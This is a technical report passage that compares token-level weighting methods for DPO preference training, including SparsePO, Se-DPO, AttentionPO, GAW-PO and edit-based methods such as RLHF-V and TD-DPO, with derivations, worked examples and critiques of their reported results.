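Training extra models to score tokens, as TIS-DPO does, roughly triples the compute DPO needs. Several methods avoid this by computing weights from the frozen reference model and the policy, which the run already uses. Simpler schemes use only features of the text, such as a token's position or how often it occurs.

All of these methods need to find the tokens that made one response worse than the other, but a signal can also be large for tokens that are merely rare, early or hard to predict. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels tests whether a signal depends on which response the judge preferred. TI-DPO's gradient scores didn't change after the swap, so they don't depend on that preference. They may still find the right tokens, because the loss uses the label to decide whether to raise or lower each token's probability,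 but their information about quality must come from somewhere other than the label.

This report has already covered the derivations of SparsePO, Se-DPO and AttentionPO. A fourth method, *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), weights rejected tokens by comparing gradients.

| Method | Signal | Does a label swap change the weights? | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparsePO, activation masks | Size of the reference model's activations | No | Reading activations during one pass over the data |
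| SparsePO, learned masks | The reference model's hidden states | Only through training | One small layer per model layer |
| Se-DPO | Implicit token reward and reference entropy | Only through training | About 7% more training time |
| AttentionPO | Attention while the reference model judges the pair | No | Two forward passes per pair |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between token gradients and the chosen response's gradient | Yes | 63 GPU-hours for about 209,000 pairs |

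### Masks from the reference model

For SparsePO, Christopoulou and colleagues tried sharing one mask between the log-ratio and the KL term, and also using a separate mask for each. They computed the masks in two ways.

The activation version, MaPO, computes token weights without learning them. At each position, it averages the output of an activation function over its dimensions. It then standardizes these averages across the response and averages the results over all the feed-forward, residual and attention outputs in the network.

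This formula can't produce the masks between 0 and 1 that the derivation requires, because standardized values always average zero, so some are negative unless all are zero. If the averages for one activation function over five tokens are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the standardized values are −0.95, −0.63, −0.32, 0 and 1.90. The three negative weights would train the policy in the wrong direction on those tokens. The experiments presumably included a clipping or rescaling step that the formula omits. Even then, the mask measures how strongly the reference model responds to a token and doesn't depend on the preference.

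The learned version uses a vector w and a bias b for each layer l of the reference model. With H as the layer's hidden state at the token, the layer's mask is

$$m^{(l)}_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(H^{(l)}(y^t)\cdot w^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A final set of weights combines the layers and passes the result through another ReLU, which is why many masks are exactly zero. For a model with 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, one mask needs about 49,000 parameters, a negligible amount. ReLU has no upper limit, so this formula doesn't enforce the range from 0 to 1 either.

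The preference loss trains these parameters alongside the policy. With m as the number inside σ and ℓ_t as the token log-ratio, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's weight is −βσ(−m)ℓ_t in the chosen response and +βσ(−m)ℓ_t in the rejected one. In the Canberra pair, training raises the weights on "Canberra" and "Sydney" and lowers the weights on both full stops, whose log-ratios have moved against the label. So the masks grow where the policy has already moved in the preferred direction. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the gradient with respect to every weight is also zero.

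This could amplify whatever the policy learns first. Sharing the same w across all tokens guards against this, because positions with similar hidden states get similar weights and the mask averages over many pairs. Christopoulou and colleagues first used separate networks for chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted. This is unsurprising, because a network that weights only one type of response can lower the loss without learning anything about the tokens.

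The derivation assumes that the mask depends only on earlier tokens. Such a mask gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same weight because both follow the same prompt, so it can mark the answer's position but cannot single out the wrong answer. If H is instead the state after the model has read the token, the mask can tell the two cities apart but no longer fits the derivation.

### How sparsity moves with β

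On film reviews, with separate masks for the two terms, about 80% of the log-ratio masks were zero at first. This share rose slightly, then fell for the rest of training, to as little as 20%. Raising β slowed the fall until β reached 0.8, after which the trend reversed. The KL masks simply had more zeros at higher β, and fewer than 20% zeros when β was low enough.

Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that at low β, the masked KL term dominates the loss because most log-ratio masks are zero and most KL masks are not. At high β, both masks are mostly zero and the policy learns little. β values between 0.6 and 4 gave intermediate sparsity across their tasks. In SparsePO, β therefore sets the scale of the implicit reward and also affects how many tokens contribute to the loss.

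The best sparsity was 60–80% for helpfulness and harmlessness and 20–40% for summaries and code. One proposed explanation is that a single toxic term can decide a harmlessness judgment, while a program runs correctly only if nearly all of it is right. This is sensible, but the helpfulness runs also used an L1 penalty, which pushes mask values toward zero and probably accounts for some of the difference.

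The coloured examples are less conclusive. For a positive review, the separate log-ratio mask highlighted "watch it again", which expresses enjoyment. The shared mask highlighted more of the text and was noisier. One review can't show how often the mask highlights such phrases.

Comparing a learned mask with a random one is a better test. Christopoulou and colleagues did this with Pythia-410M, trained on 7,000 preference pairs. Average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard 2 were 8.14 for the learned mask, 7.51 for a mask with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 7.01 for a learned mask restricted to values of 0 or 1.

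The learned mask's 0.63-point lead over random weights doesn't show that it finds important tokens. The lead is smaller than the effect of changing the weight decay on the mask, which moved the learned mask's score between 7.46 and 8.14. The comparison uses the best of the five settings, and at a weight decay of 0.001 the learned mask scored below the random one. The lead also comes entirely from IFEval, where the model trained with the learned mask followed all the instructions in 68 of 541 prompts and the one trained with the random mask did so in 52, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. On the other five tests, the random mask averaged higher, 4.54 against 4.28.

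### Implicit reward divided by noise

Se-DPO computes its token weights from the policy in training. Zhao and colleagues start from the size of the implicit token reward, |r̂_t|, assuming that a token matters more if DPO has changed its probability more. Because a large value can also be noise, they look for the weights that minimize the noise in the sum inside σ.

Suppose that each estimate is r̂_t = r*_t + ε_t, where r* is the true reward and ε is independent noise with variance σ_t². The weighted sum Σ c_t r̂_t then has noise variance Σ c_t²σ_t². Minimizing this while holding Σ c_t|r*_t| fixed gives

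$$c_t\;\propto\;\frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

If two tokens have rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 and equally noisy estimates, their weights should be in the ratio 2 to 1. If the first estimate has four times the noise variance of the second, the ratio becomes 1 to 2.

The algebra is correct, but the constraint uses the absolute value of the reward. A chosen token with a reward of −0.2 counts as much toward the fixed total as one with +0.2, even though it lowers the score of the chosen response. The rule therefore preserves the total amount of change DPO has made, which may differ from the amount of evidence for the preference.

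Neither the true reward r* nor the noise σ² is observable, so Zhao and colleagues substitute |r̂_t| for r* and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution for σ². They argue that when the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, a small change in the policy produces a large change in the log-ratio. They tracked 200 samples through a DPO run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between reference entropy and the variance of each implicit reward over the later checkpoints.

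However, a reward that grows across checkpoints because the policy is learning a real preference can vary as much as one that fluctuates at random. Entropy is also high where several answers are possible, which is often where a response goes right or wrong.

The rejected response in the Canberra pair shows the effect. Suppose the reference model's remaining probability goes to one other city at the first position and to one alternative token at each later position. The two columns on the right show the weights scaled to average 1.

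| Rejected token | Log-ratio | Reference entropy | Weight from reward size | Weight from reward size ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.693 | 1.09 | 2.84 | 1.95 |
| is | −0.105 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| the | −0.105 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| capital | −0.223 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| . | +0.095 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Dividing by entropy cuts the weight of the only wrong word by almost a third and more than doubles the weight of "is". The reference model's entropy was low at "is", so even a small shift there counts as strong evidence.

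Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and variance weakens where implicit rewards are large, and that the ratio becomes unstable where entropy is close to zero. They therefore replaced the formula with a network of 16 hidden units and 65 parameters, which takes |r̂_t| and the entropy and outputs a weight they call the token's credit. The network learns from the preference loss. They scale the weights to a mean of 1 in each response, for the reasons given in the section on weights and the KL constraint.

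In the paper's ablations on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both signals were useful, and weighting by |r̂_t| alone improved on DPO. The fixed ratio did not consistently beat either signal alone. This agrees with the example above, where entropy lowers the weight of the deciding word as well as that of noise.

Training took only slightly longer than DPO, at 103.7 minutes against 97.1. A DPO run that stores the reference model's log-probabilities in advance could also store the entropies, which would add one number per token.

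The network's small input is a weakness because it leaves out the token, the surrounding text and the label. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, variable names got more credit than comment markers in code, and character names got high credit in stories. Line breaks got high credit in poetry, which Zhao and colleagues explain by their role in a poem's structure. But Chen and colleagues found large implicit rewards on line breaks in arithmetic solutions, where they mean nothing. If a line break in a poem and one in an arithmetic solution have the same reward size and entropy, the network must give them the same weight before scaling.

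### Does token importance drift?

The case for recomputing weights during training rests on two measurements of drift. In an ordinary DPO run, the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training overlapped by 56% with those late in training. In a separate Se-DPO run, Zhao and colleagues found that the top 20% of tokens by learned credit at the start and at the end overlapped by only 33.6%, and that the rank correlation between early and final credits was 0.493.

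Two random selections of 20% of the tokens would overlap by 20%, so early credit predicts final credit only slightly better than chance. Credits change partly because the implicit rewards change and partly because the network's 65 parameters do, and these are still close to their starting values early in the run. The entropies don't contribute because the reference model is frozen. The 33.6% therefore overstates how much the underlying signal moved, and the 56% for implicit rewards measures that better.

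A token's importance may also stay the same while the policy's estimate of it changes. "Sydney" is the wrong answer at every step of training, but the estimate of how much each token matters can change because it was poor to begin with. In that case, drift is a reason to distrust early weights rather than to keep updating the weights during training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with Static-Credit, a variant that computes the credits once and freezes them. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it won 30.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 29.6% for DPO and 34.2% for Se-DPO. They conclude that the credits have to be updated as the policy changes. But Static-Credit computes its credits at the end of the warmup, the initial phase in which every weight is 1. By default the warmup lasts only about 4% of training, and they say the rewards are noisiest then. Using frozen credits computed at the end of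 a completed run would separate the benefit of updating the credits from the benefit of computing them later.

The warmup itself has a clear purpose. When training begins, all log-ratios are close to zero, and scaling the weights to a mean of 1 would turn tiny random differences into large ones. Its length turned out to matter a great deal:

| Warmup (share of training) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
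|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.57 | 33.03 | 22.1 |
| 4% (default) | 34.20 | 32.60 | 28.8 |
| 20% | 31.15 | 31.50 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 32.08 | 32.53 | 25.2 |

A warmup of 20% did worse than one of 4% on all three measures, although it should give better weights if implicit rewards become more reliable as training proceeds. The longer warmup also left less time for the weights to act, which could have contributed to the worse results. DPO scored 23.2% on Arena-Hard. Se-DPO beat it by 5.6 points with the default warmup and was slightly behind with no warmup or with 20%. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The score also goes up, down and up again as the warmup gets longer, so some of the default setting's advantage is probably luck.

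### Attention while the model judges the pair

AttentionPO, by Huang and colleagues, weights each response token by how much the reference model attends to it when choosing the better of two responses. The method puts both responses into a prompt, without the preference label, and has the model answer with one letter. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and it assigns each of them a share. The method takes the last layer's attention shares from the answer to each response token and averages them over the attention heads. It then repeats the procedure with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results, which reduces the effect of position in the prompt. Finally, it scales the weights in each response to a mean of 1.

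Before scaling the weights, Huang and colleagues reset the first token's weight to the average weight in responses of at least five tokens. They do this because language models tend to attend heavily to the first token of a text whatever it is, an effect known as an attention sink. The first token of a response received 12.55% of the attention in Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning only, and 8.25% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

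The judge's attention seems more likely than activations to track quality, because the model is judging the responses. However, AttentionPO doesn't check the judge's verdict against the label, so it still uses the attention when the reference model prefers the response that people rejected. The text also splits into tokens differently inside the judge prompt, so a few tokens have no match and get a weight of zero. Usually more than 95% of tokens have a match.

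Huang and colleagues list the most heavily weighted tokens as evidence that the weights are meaningful. For the SFT model, most of them are judgment words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral", and for the instruction-tuned model they include "doesn" and "wouldn". But the list ranks tokens by their share of the attention in a response, which depends on the response's length. A token with average attention in a five-token response has a share of 0.2, and only one of the forty listed tokens exceeds that. "True" and "Neutral" are typical of short answers to classification questions, where every token has a large share. Multiplying each share by the response's length, as the loss does, would remove this bias from the ranking.

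The experiments that change the source of the weights say more. All of the following trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the weights | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (DPO) | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Last-layer attention (AttentionPO) | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Same, with the attention sink left in | 61.14 | 6.93 | 51.64 |
| Attention combined over all layers | 54.84 | 6.71 | 48.23 |
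| Attention from the SFT model | 48.54 | 6.99 | 45.71 |
| Importance scores the model writes out | 57.95 | 6.89 | 61.41 |

Huang and colleagues report that leaving the sink in makes every benchmark worse, but the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose slightly. With the sink in place, the first token gets about 30 times the average weight, although it is usually part of a stock opening phrase. If the gain depended on weighting the right tokens, putting this much weight on an uninformative one should make results clearly worse, but they were clearly worse only on MT-Bench.

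Attention from the first and last layers worked better than attention from the middle layers, and the last layer worked best. No information has passed between tokens when the first layer computes its attention, so that attention depends only on which tokens appear and where, and can't reflect a comparison of the two responses. If first-layer weights help, token identity and position must account for at least some of the effect.

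The best evidence that the weights depend on more than position and common words is that it matters which model computes them. Weights from the weaker SFT model gave the instruction-tuned model no advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval and lowered its Arena-Hard score by eight points. Weights from the instruction-tuned model raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval score from 21.55% to 26.97% and its Arena-Hard score from 49.72% to 58.21%, though its MT-Bench score fell slightly.

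For the last row of the table, the model split each response into phrases and rated their importance from 1 to 5. It often failed to reproduce the text exactly, so only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs were usable, and Huang and colleagues trained on them for five epochs instead of one. The Arena-Hard score was the highest in the table by seven points, but the different data and training length make it hard to attribute this lead to the ratings. None of these experiments used random weights, which would have shown how much of the AlpacaEval gain comes simply from uneven weights.

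### Gradients that agree with the chosen response

GAW-PO assesses how much harm the loss would do by lowering a rejected token's probability. A rejected response usually contains a lot of correct content, and DPO lowers the probability of that content too. Because all tokens share the network's parameters, this can also lower the probability of the same content in the chosen response.

Let g_t be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability, and g⁺ the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability. Moving the parameters a small step η in the direction −g_t makes the rejected token less likely. To first order, it changes the chosen response's log-probability by

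$$-\eta\,\langle g_t,\,g^+\rangle.$$

If the dot product is positive, lowering the probability of the rejected token also lowers that of the chosen response, so the token should get a low weight. If it is negative, lowering the rejected token's probability raises that of the chosen response.

Dutulescu and colleagues compute two such scores, using the gradient of the paired chosen response and the average gradient of all the chosen responses in the dataset. They take the larger as s_t and set the weight to

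$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1.

The fraction inside σ is always between −1 and 1, so the weights range only from 0.27 to 0.73, although the paper describes them as lying between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens close to 1. A token unrelated to the chosen response gets 0.5. Even the most clearly wrong token gets less than three quarters of the weight it has in DPO, and no token gets more than 2.7 times the weight of another. In AttentionPO, the heaviest token often has more than 30 times the average weight.

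Taking the larger score protects shared content well but is poor at singling out errors, because it discards the lower score even when that score shows strong conflict. If a token scores −0.8 against its paired response and −0.1 against the dataset average, the method uses −0.1. This will happen often, because averaging over many different responses shortens the gradient and brings its dot products closer to zero. In the paper's data, the larger score came from the paired response for 79% of tokens and from the average for 21%.

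Dutulescu and colleagues also depart from the formula above for the chosen gradient, multiplying each chosen token's gradient by 1/(2(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability. The factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 50 at p = 0.99. This prevents the few tokens that surprised the model from determining the gradient's direction. The score then measures agreement with the chosen response as a whole, but no longer exactly measures the change in that response's probability.

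Storing a gradient for every token would be impossible for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the method uses two shortcuts. First, it measures gradients only in an adapter of about 160 million parameters, which is attached to the frozen starting model and covers the main directions of each weight matrix. Second, it avoids computing the token gradients one by one. The dot product ⟨g_t, v⟩ is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the parameters move in direction v, and a single forward-mode differentiation pass gives this rate for every token in the response. Computing the weights still takes 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but later runs from the same starting model can reuse them.

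Dutulescu and colleagues' worked examples are the most convincing among these methods, because a token's weight changes with its role. One prompt required a JSON array and nothing else. The rejected response opened with a code fence, which got a high weight, while the drug names it had copied correctly got low weights. Elsewhere, where no instruction ruled it out, the same fence got a low weight. In a chemistry question, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. When an invented item spanned several tokens, the first had a high weight and the rest had low weights, since they only completed the word. Dutulescu and colleagues chose the three examples, so we don't know how typical they are.

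The control experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at β = 0.002, a setting at which plain DPO collapses. It compared the weights with a constant weight equal to their average and with random weights between 0 and 1. In a further variant, the chosen gradients were sorted into two clusters, and the two cluster averages replaced the single dataset average. The last column below averages the ten tests other than HumanEval+.

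| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 tests | HumanEval+ (programming) | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient agreement | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |
| Gradient agreement, two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |

Halving the weight on every rejected token prevents the collapse, so most of the benefit at this β doesn't depend on choosing tokens. Gradient agreement adds 2.1 points to the average, and more than half of that comes from a single programming test. The three kinds of weights gave nearly the same results on the mathematics tests.

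The HumanEval+ result looks fragile. The two-cluster variant changes only the second reference direction and scores about the same as the main method on the other ten tests, but it scores 12 points lower on HumanEval+. With four or eight clusters, the score returned to about 75.6. If such a small change in the weights can cause a 12-point drop, the gap between gradient agreement and equal weights on this test may partly reflect instability at a very low β. Gradient agreement's lead on the other ten tests is smaller, averaging one point, but probably more reliable. It includes gains of 2.8 points on reasoning problems and 3.3 on another programming test, both well beyond the variation between runs.

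The random weights range from 0 to 1, while the method's weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so the random run could do worse because its weights are more extreme as well as uninformative. Shuffling the method's weights among the tokens of each response would keep the spread the same and test only whether the weights are on the right tokens.

### Position, frequency and matching words

Token weights based only on the text take almost no compute, so weights computed from the model ought to perform better to justify the extra compute. Huang and colleagues describe one text-only method, D²PO, as using weights that decay over the response, so earlier tokens count more.

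The implied reward drops at the token where an error first appears, so weighting early tokens more heavily emphasizes the cause when responses diverge early, as in the Canberra pair. But in a long calculation the mistake may come late, where a decay like the one Liu and colleagues tried in TIS-DPO would give it little weight.

In the TI-DPO ablations on GSM8K and IFEval, weighting tokens by a bell curve centered on the middle of the response scored within half a point of weighting them by gradient scores, which take more compute. A bell curve gives the opening tokens low weight and a decay from the first token gives them high weight, so it is unlikely that both weightings identify the important tokens. Uneven weights may help even when they don't identify those tokens, or the tests may be too small to show the difference.

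Token frequency is another statistic that takes little compute. Saini and colleagues leave very common tokens out of the DPO sum. In most cases this should do little harm, since DPO's upward and downward pushes on these tokens roughly cancel. But a mask based on frequency alone could well remove a common word that decides the answer, such as "not" in "the drug is not safe". Rare tokens can also be unimportant, such as an unusual name copied correctly from the prompt.

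Comparing the two responses addresses more directly what made one worse. AAO, a 2025 method that Dutulescu and colleagues describe and rerun, compares each token with those in the other response and gives less weight to tokens with a close match. This isolates the error in the Canberra pair, because "Sydney" is the only word in the rejected response that doesn't appear in the chosen one. However, AAO compares input embeddings, which represent a token without its context. In an arithmetic example from Dutulescu and colleagues, the rejected response uses "2" as a wrong operand. The chosen response also contains a "2", in a different place, so AAO treats the error as shared content.

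OTPO, also from 2025, compares tokens by their hidden states. These depend on context, so a "2" in the wrong place should be further from a "2" in the right place than it is in AAO. According to Huang and colleagues, OTPO estimates the weights from the Euclidean distances between these states. It uses optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets of points with the smallest total distance. Zhao and colleagues list the optimal transport solver as the extra computation OTPO needs.

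How well such matching works depends on the pair of responses. In UltraFeedback, different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, which may differ in structure, length and tone as well as correctness. Most tokens then have no close counterpart, and a distance can't distinguish a factual error from a different phrasing of the same fact. The comparison is much more informative when the chosen response is a corrected copy of the rejected one, because the tokens that differ are the ones somebody deliberately changed.

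## Token labels from edited and corrected responses

An editor can produce such a pair on purpose by changing the rejected response as little as possible until it is acceptable. The corrected copy becomes the chosen response. A minimal edit adds information that no calculation on the original pair could supply, because the editor had to know what was wrong.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, explain the advantage of corrections by separating the difference between two responses into the behavior people prefer, shallow habits that happen to accompany it (such as particular words), and random variation in phrasing. A ranking of two independently written responses mixes all three, while a correction should isolate the preferred behavior. They worked on models that describe images, where mistakes are usually local. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), also about image models, likewise notes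 that hallucinated content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful response.

Minimal edits also narrow down which tokens can account for a preference. Before the first change, both responses contain the same tokens in the same context, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel in the DPO loss, leaving only the first changed token and the tokens after it. The pair still doesn't determine how to divide credit between a changed token and the unchanged tokens after it, but edit labels assign the credit to the changed token by convention.

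### From an edit to token labels

The editor can be a person, a stronger model or the model being trained. Yu and colleagues asked human annotators to rewrite the hallucinated segments of image descriptions. In *TLCR*, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the prompt and both responses and asked it to improve the rejected one with minimal changes, so the chosen response served only as a hint about what the judge wanted. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 2 a reference solution and had it correct their model's wrong solutions. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 both to correct bad responses and to make good ones worse. In *T-REG*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the model being trained wrote the comparative rewrites itself.

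A program then aligns the two texts. A common method is to find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The tokens outside it are treated as changed. Yoon and colleagues, like Chen, Zhou and colleagues, use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Lai and colleagues look for the longest unbroken run of tokens that both texts share, then repeat the search on either side of it.

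In TLCR, the labels follow directly from the alignment:

| Change | Label in the rejected response | Label in the corrected response |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Old token negative | New token positive |
| Deletion | Deleted token negative | None |
| Insertion | None | Inserted token positive |
| No change | Neutral | Neutral |

A loss can use the labels as weights, giving changed tokens more influence than unchanged ones. Like attention weights, these weights depend on later text, so the exact derivation with local KL strengths does not cover them.

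### One wrong city in a 12-word answer

Suppose a model writes "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon and opened to visitors in 1889." The editor replaces "Lyon" with "Paris". If each word counts as one token and the full stop is left out, the mask for both responses is 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0. Partway through training, the summed log-ratios might be:

| Part of the answer | Mask | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
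| The Eiffel Tower stands in | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Paris / Lyon | 1 | +0.40 | −1.20 |
| and opened to visitors in 1889 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Sum | | +0.40 | −1.60 |

The words after the city are the same in both responses, but they follow different text, so their log-ratios can differ.

Yu and colleagues call their version of the loss dense DPO. It replaces the summed log-ratio of each response with a weighted average:

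$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{t\in\text{unchanged}}\ell_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in\text{corrected}}\ell_t\Bigr],\qquad N=n_{\text{unchanged}}+\gamma\,n_{\text{corrected}}.$$

Here ℓ_t is the token log-ratio, n is the number of tokens of each kind, and γ is 5. In the example, N is 11 + 5 = 16. The chosen response scores (0 + 5 × 0.40)/16 = 0.125 and the rejected one scores (−0.40 − 5 × 1.20)/16 = −0.40.

TD-DPO weights only the rejected response, giving changed tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5. The rejected score becomes 0.5 × (−0.40) + 2 × (−1.20) = −2.60. The table below compares the three losses at β = 0.5, the value used in RLHF-V. Its last three columns show the net push on the log-probability of a single token.

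| Loss | Input to σ | Loss value | Each token before the city | "Lyon" | Each token after "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0 | −0.134 | −0.134 |
| Dense DPO | 0.26 | 0.570 | 0 | −0.068 | −0.014 |
| TD-DPO | 1.50 | 0.201 | +0.046 | −0.182 | −0.046 |

DPO pushes down the probability of the correct words "and opened to visitors in 1889" as hard as that of the error, "Lyon". Dense DPO pushes the correct words down a fifth as hard as the error, and TD-DPO a quarter as hard.

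TD-DPO also raises the probability of the opening words. Their weight is 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, so their contributions to the loss no longer cancel. A theoretical drawback of the unequal weights is that a response's score now depends on whether it is the chosen or the rejected one in its pair, so the loss no longer fits a single reward function.

In Dense DPO, the cancellation holds only when the correction is as long as the error. If the editor had written "central Paris", N would be 21 for the chosen response but still 16 for the rejected one. Each opening word would then be pushed down slightly, about a twentieth as much as "Lyon".

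Dividing by N also lowers the effective β, as does any weighting in which the token weights sum to 1 within a response. If five of a description's 64 tokens are corrected, N is 84, so each unchanged token has a weight of 1/84 and each corrected token has a weight of 5/84, compared with 1 for every token in DPO.

### Corrections in a direct loss

RLHF-V is the earliest of these methods, and its 2023 results are now out of date. Yu and colleagues collected responses from Muffin, an image model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, to 1,400 prompts, and annotators corrected them. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects made up 41% of the corrections, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 17%. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

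Human judges then looked for hallucinations in answers to 146 test questions. The percentages Yu and colleagues report convert into whole numbers of answers:

| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Wrong objects | Wrong positions | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| After fine-tuning on visual questions only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Plus corrections, plain DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
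| Plus corrections, dense DPO | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |

Half of the total improvement came from fine-tuning on a dataset of questions about images, before the model saw any corrections. Most of the rest came from the corrections. The weight on corrected segments accounts for three answers out of 146, which is well within noise. Dense DPO made fewer mistakes about positions than plain DPO but more about numbers. If the plain DPO run used the ordinary sum at the same β, the comparison also mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of a much larger effective β.

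Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, and found that 200 corrected responses lowered the hallucination rate about as much as the ranked pairs did. This is stronger evidence for editing than the comparison of losses, although the ranked pairs probably came from another model's answers, which could make them less useful for correcting Muffin. Later work on image models, such as CHiP, still weights the segments that differ.

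TD-DPO is a 2026 test of the same idea with a text model. Lai and colleagues wanted to reduce sycophancy in Chinese dialogues between a model in the role of therapist and an autistic child. A therapist who follows the usual method neither affirms a wrong answer nor lets the child change the subject. Their data procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 replaces the child's last reply in a real dialogue with a factual error or an evasion.
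2. A therapist model, already fine-tuned on real sessions, answers the new reply.
3. GPT-4.1 judges the answer. If it is sycophantic, it becomes the rejected response and GPT-4.1 corrects it with minimal edits.
4. If the answer is good, it becomes the chosen response and GPT-4.1 makes a sycophantic version of it.

One response in each pair therefore comes from the therapist model. An expert removed pairs that broke the therapeutic rules, leaving 912 of 1,000 training pairs and 182 of 200 test pairs.

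Lai and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often each avoided sycophancy on the 182 test dialogues. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, TD-DPO scored 88.5%, 89.0% and 92.3%, against 78.6%, 79.7% and 86.8% for DPO. A human expert who judged the same answers found similar gaps. TD-DPO's lead over other token-weighting methods is less consistent. OTPO, which weights tokens by matching hidden states and needs no edits, scored 90.1% on the Qwen model with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With DeepSeek as the judge, it beat TD-DPO by one answer.

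Their ablations on the Qwen model show which choices mattered. The last column is a shared token's weight in the chosen response minus its weight in the rejected one.

| Variant | Non-sycophantic answers (%) | Average length (tokens) | Repeated four-token sequences (%) | Net weight on shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 58.24 | 9.54 | 0.98 | – |
| DPO | 86.81 | 17.76 | 4.13 | 0 |
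| Weights on the chosen response only | 80.77 | 17.16 | 5.28 | −0.5 |
| Weights on both responses | 90.11 | 11.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Changed tokens only, in both responses | 87.91 | 9.32 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Weights on the rejected response only (TD-DPO) | 92.31 | 7.75 | 0.33 | +0.5 |

DPO made the answers repetitive and nearly twice as long. Lai and colleagues explain this with two measurements. DPO gave the end-of-response token a much lower probability than the starting model did at the point where the reference answer ended. It also changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, though both methods changed those of edited tokens by nearly the same amount. They conclude that lower weights on shared tokens prevent needless drift.

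The last column suggests an additional explanation. The end token occurs in both responses, so if the program counts it as shared, TD-DPO raises its probability on balance, while weighting only the chosen response lowers it. Among the three variants that use weights of 2 and 0.5, answers get shorter as the net weight rises. Some of TD-DPO's benefit may therefore come from favoring everything in the chosen response, including the end token, rather than from finding the error. Giving every rejected token the same weight below 1 could test this.

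Lai and colleagues also chose 2 and 0.5 from a sweep that measured the same score they report, so the best result probably overstates the method's performance slightly. On a separate sycophancy dataset, split 9:1 between training and test, TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the best baseline and 70.8% for DPO.

T-REG adds a term to the DPO loss, using token rewards that Lai and colleagues describe as inferred from the model's own comparative rewrites. Zhou and colleagues interpret the term as supervised fine-tuning with weights that concentrate on high-reward tokens, so it reinforces good tokens but doesn't penalize bad ones. Since the model supplies its own rewards, the method needs no annotator or stronger model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, these rewards worked at least as well as implicit token rewards from a DPO-trained model, and the term also improved SimPO.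 However, a model won't mark a mistake it can't detect, so its labels are probably weakest on the errors that a human editor would catch.

### Corrections that train a reward model

Labels in a direct loss apply only to the text that the editor marked. A reward model trained on the same labels can score new text that the policy writes, which makes reinforcement learning possible. TLCR and RLMEC (Chen, Zhou and colleagues), both from 2024, use reward models this way with Llama 2 models.

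In TLCR, a classifier reads the prompt and the response up to and including a token, and outputs the probability D that the token is positive. Its training target is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During PPO, each token receives the reward

$$r_t=2D_t-1.$$

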